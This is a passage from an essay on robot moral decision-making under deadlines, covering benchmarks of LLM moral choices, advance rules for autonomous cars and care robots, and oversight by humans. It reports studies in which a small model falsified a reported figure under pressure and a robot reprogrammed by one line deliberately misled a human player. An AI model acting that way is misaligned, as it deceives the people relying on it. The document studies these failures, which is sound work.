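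Extra reasoning reduced these violations, particularly for smaller models, although the GPT models did not improve consistently between medium and high effort. Training also helped. A robotics model first learned from 200 examples that listed every object, marked whether each met the limit, and then gave an answer. Further training penalised it for pointing to a forbidden object. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models compared, and its reasoning was half as long. The shorter reasoning may be as valuable as the better answers when a robot has a deadline.

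Designers can also separate the forecast from the judgement. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, use a vision-language model to choose among futures that a world model has predicted:

1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes several different action plans.
2. The world model predicts the compressed states that each plan would lead to.
3. A vision-language model, trained to interpret those states, describes each outcome in words.
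4. It compares the descriptions with the task and the user's wishes, and picks a plan for the robot to carry out.

This is a consequence engine made of learned parts. The law-abiding robot arm needed a separate probe for each kind of fact, such as the cube's position. A model that describes outcomes in words could describe a hazard that nobody had trained a probe to detect, but only if the world model has preserved the relevant detail. If the predicted state omits the glass of bleach, even a perfect judge will approve the plan that knocks it over.

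Each description also takes time. If the model took half a second per description and wrote them one after another, describing six plans would take 3 seconds, twice the stairwell robot's time budget. Writing them in parallel would be faster, but the final comparison would still have to wait for the slowest description. The method therefore seems better suited to choosing how to pick up a fragile object than to stopping a fall.

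### Agreeing with a rule and breaking it

A model can give the right moral answer when asked and then choose the wrong action. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this with 248 written scenarios that put a character under pressure to break a moral norm. In one, a hospital worker called Dana has to report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would bring a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers.

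OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do. But when the prompt put the model in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, it took an action it had judged wrong, which was more often than without the pressure.

The gap depended on how developers trained the model after its initial training on text. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Ai2's Tulu 3 start from the same weights, but only Meta's model showed the gap. Results for one model therefore don't carry over to a closely related model, and a robot maker would have to test the exact version it installs.

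Reblitz-Richardson let the models reason before judging but required an immediate one-letter reply when they acted. A robot with a slow reasoning model and a fast action model has a similar split, so it could break a rule that its reasoning model judges to be right. The experiment used fixed text options and no robots, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

One remedy was to have the model reason about the stakes before acting. On both models with the gap, this reduced wrong choices more than an equally long task unrelated to morality, so the benefit didn't come simply from producing more text. But the extra reasoning takes time, and it moved the models towards the written rule even when following it harmed someone who wasn't present. On Llama 3.1, the effect in those cases was only about a seventh as large. For example, a robot that needs a nurse's approval to enter a room might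 reason about the rule and then wait outside while a resident lies on the floor.

### When the presentation changes the choice

Li and colleagues built ABHBench from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player controls androids. In one dilemma, an expert offers information that could protect people, but only if the android shoots another android. In a second dilemma, the android can take a gun from a violent man who is threatening a child. The researchers varied how they presented these choices.

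| Change in presentation | Model | Choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option listed second instead of first | o3-mini | Take the gun | 64.4% | 39.0% |
| Model as observer instead of android | Gemma 3 27B | Shoot | 38.1% | 91.5% |
| Model as observer instead of android | o3 | Shoot | 87.3% | 50.0% |
| Game scene instead of short text | GPT-4.1 mini | Shoot | 100% | 0% |
| Latest picture instead of a grid of 16 | Mistral Small 3.2 | Shoot | 39.0% | 93.2% |

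Some of these changes could be reasonable, because the game scene contains details that the short text leaves out and that may be morally relevant. The order of the options is morally irrelevant, so a model whose answer depends on it is unreliable in that case. The table shows some of the largest effects. All 12 models averaged above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means that order makes no difference.

The last row is the most worrying for robotics. Sending one camera picture instead of 16 would probably speed up the answer, so an engineer might do this to meet a deadline without realising that it could alter a moral choice. Changing the picture format had no effect on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o3 in the same game scene, so the risk varies greatly between models.

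Li and colleagues cancelled the effect of order by presenting every ordering equally often and combining the answers. This required at least 118 queries per decision, which is practical for a benchmark but not for a robot with 1.5 seconds to decide. A robot could instead send two queries at once with the options reversed, and use its fallback action if the answers differ. This would catch some unstable choices, but nobody has shown that it would catch enough. It also couldn't detect a wrong choice that is the same in both orders.

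### Moral tests with the clock stopped

In the original game, about 70% of the moral decisions have a countdown. Li and colleagues paused the game while each model answered, because most models couldn't reply within the few seconds allowed. They also scripted most physical actions to succeed. For example, if a model decides that its android should run and catch a falling child, the android catches the child.

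This is sensible for a benchmark of moral preferences because it keeps slow servers and clumsy movements from affecting the scores. But slowness and clumsiness are common ways for a robot to fail, and the scores don't measure them. A model that picks the rescue after 6 seconds gets the same score as one that picks it after 1 second.

Stopping the clock while a model decides also hides whether a robot would stay still by choice or because the decision came too late. In a scene where a violent father threatens a child, GLM-4.5V always selected moving to protect her, while GPT-4o mini did so only 9.7% of the time. The reason in GPT-4o mini's output was that staying still would let the android assess the situation. With the clock running, the android would also stay still if the decision to protect her came too late, so the test would have to record the cause.

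*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) treats safety as a matter of the decisions a robot makes while acting, including whether it responds in time, rather than its answers to questions about hazards. Researchers could measure moral judgement in the same way by running each scenario twice, once paused while the robot decides and once in real time, and comparing the results.

| Clock stopped | Clock running | Most likely explanation |
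|---|---|---|
| Right choice | Right action in time | The judgement survives the deadline |
| Right choice | Wrong action in time | The judgement gets worse in a hurry |
| Right choice | No action in time | The system is too slow |
| Wrong choice | Wrong action in time | The values or the forecast are wrong |
| Wrong choice | Right outcome | A quick guess or the default happened to help |

The deadline should come from the physical situation, as it does in the ASIMOV clips, and the robot or a realistic simulator should carry out the chosen action. The scenarios should also include people who need no help, such as a resident who can manage the stairs and wants to use them. Otherwise a robot that always intervened would get a perfect score. Repeating each scenario with different wording and camera images would show whether the choice is stable, and asking the model separately for its judgement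 would show whether its actions match that judgement.

The reference judgements also need care. Three of the benchmark's own developers rated the options in ABHBench, and they counted refusing to shoot the android as a failure to protect humans, which many people would dispute. Deadlines also change what people choose. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which people in a hurry helped virtual strangers less often, and a study of *Detroit* in which players under time pressure chose the moral option more often. Researchers therefore have to decide which people to compare the robot with. People who had time to reflect seem better for judging which action was right, while people who had the same few seconds as the robot seem better for judging whether it did worse than a person would have done.

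Finally, the test has to be large. If a robot handled 287 independent scenarios (the number of ASIMOV clips) without a mistake, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 1%. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot with a 1% error rate and 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes daily.

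## Which judgements should people make in advance

The robot at the stairwell has 1.5 seconds to decide what to do, but the people who build it can spend years on the same question. Designers, regulators and the public can argue about a rule, try it in simulation and change it before the robot meets anybody. A rule made this way can help the robot behave well even when it has too little time to work out the right action for itself.

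Deciding in advance saves only computing time. The robot still needs 0.3 seconds to sense and 1.2 seconds to drive, so no rule will get it to the stairs before somebody who runs the 4.2 metres there at more than 2.8 metres per second. A judgement made years earlier also can't take account of facts that nobody knew then.

### A driver's reflex and a programmer's choice

Suppose a small animal startles a driver, who swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Lin (2016) thinks the driver is unlikely to be prosecuted for this alone, because the driver reacted in a split second, without malice or forethought. A programmer who decides how a car will swerve isn't reacting to an emergency. Lin therefore holds programmers and manufacturers responsible for making better decisions than a startled driver would.

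Lin has also put the contrast more strongly. An article listed by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, quotes him as saying that a death resulting from programmed behaviour "looks more like premeditated homicide". This goes too far if the programmer is trying to reduce deaths and has no idea who will be on the road. Such a programmer is more like an engineer deciding where to put a crash barrier than a murderer who wants a particular person dead. But Lin is right that the programmer can't use lack of time as an excuse.

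Unlike a driver, a programmer has plenty of time to think about what the car should do. But the programmer can't see the road as the driver can, and so can plead a lack of information. It seems fair to blame programmers for failing to prepare for situations they could have foreseen, and much less fair to blame them for situations they couldn't have foreseen.

Every accident changes what people could have foreseen. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) describes a 2016 crash between a Google car and a bus. Google accepted partial responsibility and promised to make its software better at predicting what buses do. Such an update can reach every car in a fleet, so the company would have a poor excuse for a second crash of the same kind.

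Nyholm also restates an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with Jilles Smids. In the trolley problem, everybody knows what each choice will lead to, and philosophy teachers tell students to ignore who would be legally or morally responsible. People who program self-driving cars have to deal with uncertain risks and can't ignore responsibility, so the trolley problem is a poor model for their work, even if it helps them clarify their values.

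A rule that many machines follow has effects that a single machine's reflex doesn't. Lin imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the one with the helmet would probably do less harm. But if every car were set to do this, the rule would penalise people for wearing helmets, and some might stop wearing them. A car couldn't predict this by simulating the next ten seconds, so the people who set the rule have to consider it beforehand.

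People disagree about who should do this thinking. The Moral Machine project asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in cartoon-like dilemmas. Its researchers argue that the public won't use cars whose choices it finds unacceptable. According to Nyholm, the philosopher John Harris replies that gut reactions to cartoons shouldn't settle matters of life and death, which call for slow legal and moral deliberation. Harris has the better argument about method, because deciding in advance is supposed to give people time to deliberate, and a quick reaction to a picture doesn't use that time. Designers can still use surveys to learn which rules people would reject.

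*The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) discusses whether every car should have the same "ethics settings". Letting each owner choose could go badly. The Moral Machine team found that people wanted their own cars to protect them and other people's cars to minimise total harm, so many owners would probably pick the selfish setting and then have to share the road with cars set the same way.

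People who plan ahead can also prevent the dilemma. When the novelist Dorothy Allison heard a puzzle about whether to send the only lifeboat to one person or to five, she asked why there weren't more lifeboats. A care home could fit a gate at the top of the stairs, which would prevent most falls there without any robot. The gate would inconvenience residents who use the stairs safely, but the staff would have months to discuss that with them.

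### Rules, tables and trained dispositions

The simplest way to make a judgement in advance is to write a fixed rule. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas describes care robots that work this way in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where eight researchers give their own views. These robots follow rules of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*" and are, in Moor's terms, implicit ethical agents.

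A rule for the stairwell might be to call out whenever somebody comes within 2 metres of the edge. The robot can apply this rule as soon as it has measured the distance, without running any rollouts. But the robot will also call out to the electrician who has come to fix the light, and it will do nothing for a resident climbing out of a window.

Some rules fix the values beforehand and leave one fact for the robot to estimate. In another of Lin's examples, a car with one passenger comes round a bend on a cliff road and meets a school bus carrying 29 people. If a collision would kill each of the 30 people with probability *p*, the expected number of deaths is 30*p*. Driving off the cliff would kill one. To minimise deaths, the car should leave the road if *p* is above 1/30. People can work out this threshold in advance, so the car only has to estimate *p*. The calculation takes almost no time,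 but a car that mistakes a shadow for a bus could drive off the cliff and kill its passenger when there was no bus to avoid.

Designers can also store a table of responses. Lin lists facts that matter when an animal runs into the road. Suppose a table covers four kinds of animal or object, three kinds of road edge, and four yes-or-no conditions: a wet road, another vehicle close behind, oncoming traffic, and children in the car. That makes 4 × 3 × 2⁴ = 192 situations. A committee could spend an hour on each and finish in about five working weeks, and the car could then look up the answer almost instantly.

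If the table also distinguishes ten speeds and ten distances, it has 19,200 entries. The committee would need more than nine years to judge them all, so it would have to write general rules instead. Lin also notes that when he was writing, sensors could not provide the data needed to answer many of his questions.

One advantage of a table is that the program can recognise some unforeseen situations. If the car detects an animal that isn't listed, the lookup finds no entry and the program can switch to its fallback action. This works only for conditions that the table includes. If nobody thought to include ice, a car on an icy road will find the entry for an ordinary wet road and follow it.

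A trained disposition is a learned policy, so the robot acts without a forecast. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan describe "bottom-up" methods, in which a neural network learns from many examples of what experts or members of the public consider right. The network can respond in milliseconds, even to situations that nobody listed. But it also responds when the situation is unlike anything in its training, often with no sign that anything is wrong. The learned filter for spills had this weakness with stiffer bags of sweets.

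Susan and Michael Anderson's method learns an explicit principle from cases on which ethicists agree, so that people can read what the machine has learned. They report that it has worked in situations they had not anticipated. An explicit principle is easier to check than a judgement made inside a neural network, but it can only use the features that somebody chose to record about each case.

Formosa and Ryan also describe hybrids. Ronald Arkin's military robot starts with fixed constraints, and a second component can tighten them in response to the results of the robot's actions but can never loosen them. This precaution is sensible for a weapon but could be dangerous at the stairwell, because a robot that becomes more reluctant to act after every mistake will eventually let people fall.

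### When a sound rule gives the wrong result

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that general principles can capture morality at all. He defends moral particularism, which holds that a fact can be a reason for an action in one situation and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If somebody has lent you a book, that is normally a reason to give it back to them, but not if you find out that they stole it from a library. A designer who accepted this would expect every list of rules, however long, to give a wrong answer in some situation.

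van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, give an example that tests the idea. A car measures its driver's breath and won't start if she has been drinking. One evening a couple have a few drinks at home, they argue, and the man becomes violent. The woman runs to her car to get away, and it refuses to start.

The rule is a good one, but here it may get her killed. A defender of principles would say the rule is too crude and needs an exception for drivers escaping serious danger. Dancy could answer that the exception needs exceptions too, for instance if a neighbour's door is open or if she is too drunk to get out of the drive without hitting someone. The designers won't think of every such case.

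But judging the case on the spot wouldn't help this car either, because its sensor can detect alcohol but not the violence that matters here. The woman already knows about the violence, so the designers could give her a button that overrides the lock. They would then have to consider everyone else who might press it.

Suppose the lock stops 10,000 drivers, of whom 10 are running from violence. If all 10 press the button and so do 5% of the others, the override allows 10 escapes and about 500 drunken journeys. The designers could reduce the harm by limiting the car to a low speed and having it alert the police whenever somebody uses the button. That would put off most people who only want to get home, but it might also put off a woman fleeing violence who is afraid of the police.

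So the example supports Dancy's doubts about complete lists of rules, but it doesn't show that the machine should do the judging. People can decide in advance who may set a rule aside and on what terms. They can also settle judgements that vary little from case to case, such as whether preventing a broken hip is worth a slight bump. No designer can know whether a particular resident wants to use the stairs today, but the resident could tell the robot at breakfast.

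### Should robots make moral judgements at all?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the breathalyser as part of a broader case against artificial moral agents, by which they mean robots that reason morally without a person's input at the time. They examine and reject six reasons that researchers give for building such robots.

In reply to the argument from safety, van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that engineers already know how to make dangerous machines safer. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. If every device that could harm somebody needed moral reasoning, kettles and phones would need it too. Some researchers argue that complex robots will meet situations their designers can't predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would keep such robots out of places where surprises are dangerous. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes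 moves its designers can't foresee, but this is safe because the worst it can do is lose a game.

They also worry that the word "moral" can lead people to believe that a robot cares about them. They propose a moratorium on selling robots described as having ethical reasoning skills, while research continues.

Formosa and Ryan answer that safety isn't always enough. A robot that is merely safe won't pull anybody out of a river. Safety also can't be used to decide which of two people a robot should protect when it can protect only one, or what it should do when safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Fabio Fossa describes a patient of sound mind who has decided to stop eating. A robot that kept feeding her without hurting her would be safe, but many people would still think it was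 doing wrong. The Andersons add a case in which a robot rightly causes harm by pushing a child over to keep him from running in front of a car.

These examples show that somebody has to make a moral judgement, but not that the robot has to make it at run time. Formosa and Ryan themselves count a very simple car as a moral agent. It swerves into whichever lane has fewer pedestrians, because its designers decided long before the emergency that the number of pedestrians is what matters. Rosas, by contrast, thinks cars that face such dilemmas should probably just follow the law, with no moral reasoning of their own.

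The e-puck failed to save either of the two stand-ins. Formosa and Ryan quote critics who said that making the robot more capable would solve the problem, while making it "more ethical" would not. A faster robot might have saved both. But the e-puck also needed a way to choose one rescue and stick to it, which its designers could have given it in advance.

It is harder to decide in advance what a robot should do when a patient refuses her medicine. Her carers can decide how much weight her wishes should have, but the robot still has to judge whether she means to refuse or is confused, and how dangerous it would be to miss this dose, though it usually has time to ask a nurse.

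Adam Poulsen proposes a compromise in which people make most of the judgements in advance. His example is a wheelchair that normally drives itself and stops when its sensors detect something close. If the user gets impatient, the wheelchair can let her steer, because her independence matters, but it takes control back whenever she is about to hit something. The designers have decided that safety always comes first, and they leave only the remaining judgements to the robot. This rule is easy to understand and test, but it has the same problem as the breathalyser, because it would stop a user who needs to push through a half-open door to escape a fire.

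Alan Winfield, who built the e-puck's engine, agrees with part of the critique. He doesn't think robots that reason explicitly about ethics are inevitable, and he is sceptical about using them outside the laboratory. In 2019 he called the proposed moratorium premature because nobody had started developing such robots commercially. That argument is weaker now that developers equip robots with models that can weigh harms. Developers generally call this safety rather than moral reasoning, so a ban that depended on a company's claims about its robot would be easy to avoid.

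### One changed line of code

Deciding on a robot's values in advance does little good if somebody can change them afterwards. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that the change can be small. They used two NAO humanoids in a guessing game, one playing a human and the other acting as its robot assistant. Two large buttons lay on the floor, and only the assistant knew which was correct.

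About once a second, the assistant considered five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted where both robots would end up, assuming the human would go wherever it pointed. It then scored each position with the curve from the dangerous table experiments, but used the distance from the incorrect button, so positions further from that button scored higher.

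Let *q*(human) be the human's score and *q*(robot) the assistant's own. One line of code determined which of these the assistant tried to maximise:

- helpful robot: *q*(human)
- competitive robot: *q*(robot)
- aggressive robot: −*q*(human)

The table shows four of the predictions, assuming that the buttons are a metre apart.

| Human is heading for | Assistant's option | Value to the helpful robot | Value to the aggressive robot |
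|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect button | Do nothing | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Incorrect button | Point to the correct one | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Correct button | Do nothing | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Correct button | Point to the incorrect one | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The helpful robot pointed out the correct button when the human was going wrong and otherwise left the human alone. The aggressive robot kept still while the human made a mistake, and misled the human when the human was about to choose correctly. The competitive robot went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did.

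Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots also makes it easier to build unethical ones, because a robot needs information about what people want and fear to help them, and the same information lets it hurt them. They consider making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. In their view, preventing misuse requires regulation and law, and people are always responsible for how a robot behaves.

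The experiment shows that a helpful robot can easily be changed into one that cheats people, which matters most for robots already in people's homes. It is weaker evidence that research on ethical robots increases the danger overall, because someone who wanted a cheating robot could build the same predictor without seeing a helpful version. The experiment also used a robot in place of the human player, and that robot always trusted the assistant's advice. A real player would presumably stop trusting it after losing a few times.

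The result also matters for how people make judgements in advance, because the more a robot can work out at run time, the more damage an attacker can do by changing a single line of its code. If an attacker reverses the rule of a robot that only stops when somebody is in its way, the robot will bump into people. That is harmful, but the robot can't deceive them because it has no model of what they want.

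### Handing the decision to a person

Designers can have the robot ask a person instead of deciding everything beforehand. This works if the person can notice the request, understand the situation, decide and reply before the robot has to act. Corti, a program that van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and advises the operator, who decides what to do. The operator is already on the phone and paying attention, so no time is lost getting someone's attention.

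A passenger in a self-driving car may not have time to take over before an accident. Lin cites simulator experiments in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain their awareness of the road, depending on what they had been doing, such as reading or napping. A typical accident allows 1 to 2 seconds. Formosa and Ryan likewise conclude that the car has to make emergency braking decisions itself, because there is no time to involve anybody.

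Whether the robot has time to ask a carer at the stairwell depends on how fast the person is walking. Suppose a carer needs 8 seconds to look at a screen and answer. If the person walks at 1.4 metres per second, the robot has only 1.5 seconds to decide, so the answer would come too late. A resident with a walking frame who moves at 0.3 metres per second takes 14 seconds to reach the edge. After allowing for sensing and driving, the robot has 12.5 seconds to decide, so the carer can answer with 4.5 seconds to spare.

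The robot could also ask earlier. To give the carer 8 seconds to respond when the faster walker approaches, it would have to send the request while that person was still 13.3 metres from the stairs. Most people that far away are going somewhere else, so the carer would get many needless requests and might start approving them without looking.

If a person can't respond in time, putting them in charge changes who gets blamed but not what happens. In 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine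 for hours in case it made a mistake, which people do badly.

Blame may fall on whoever is nearest because, as Formosa and Ryan discuss, people want to see an individual punished after a death, and an insurance scheme that all users pay into won't satisfy them. A supervisor with a button is then a convenient person to blame, even if pressing it could not have made a difference. Formosa and Ryan prefer to share responsibility among developers, owners and others, with regulations that specify in advance who is liable.

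Residents can also take part in the decision if the robot asks them early enough. Winfield suggests that an older person should be able to ask a care robot, "what would you do if I fell down?" If she dislikes the answer, she and her carers can change the setting the same day.

When a decision has to wait for the emergency, a manufacturer can test whether carers are really able to control the robot in time by running unannounced drills and timing their replies. If carers usually reply after the deadline, the robot will usually carry out its default action, and the people who chose that default should be held responsible for it.
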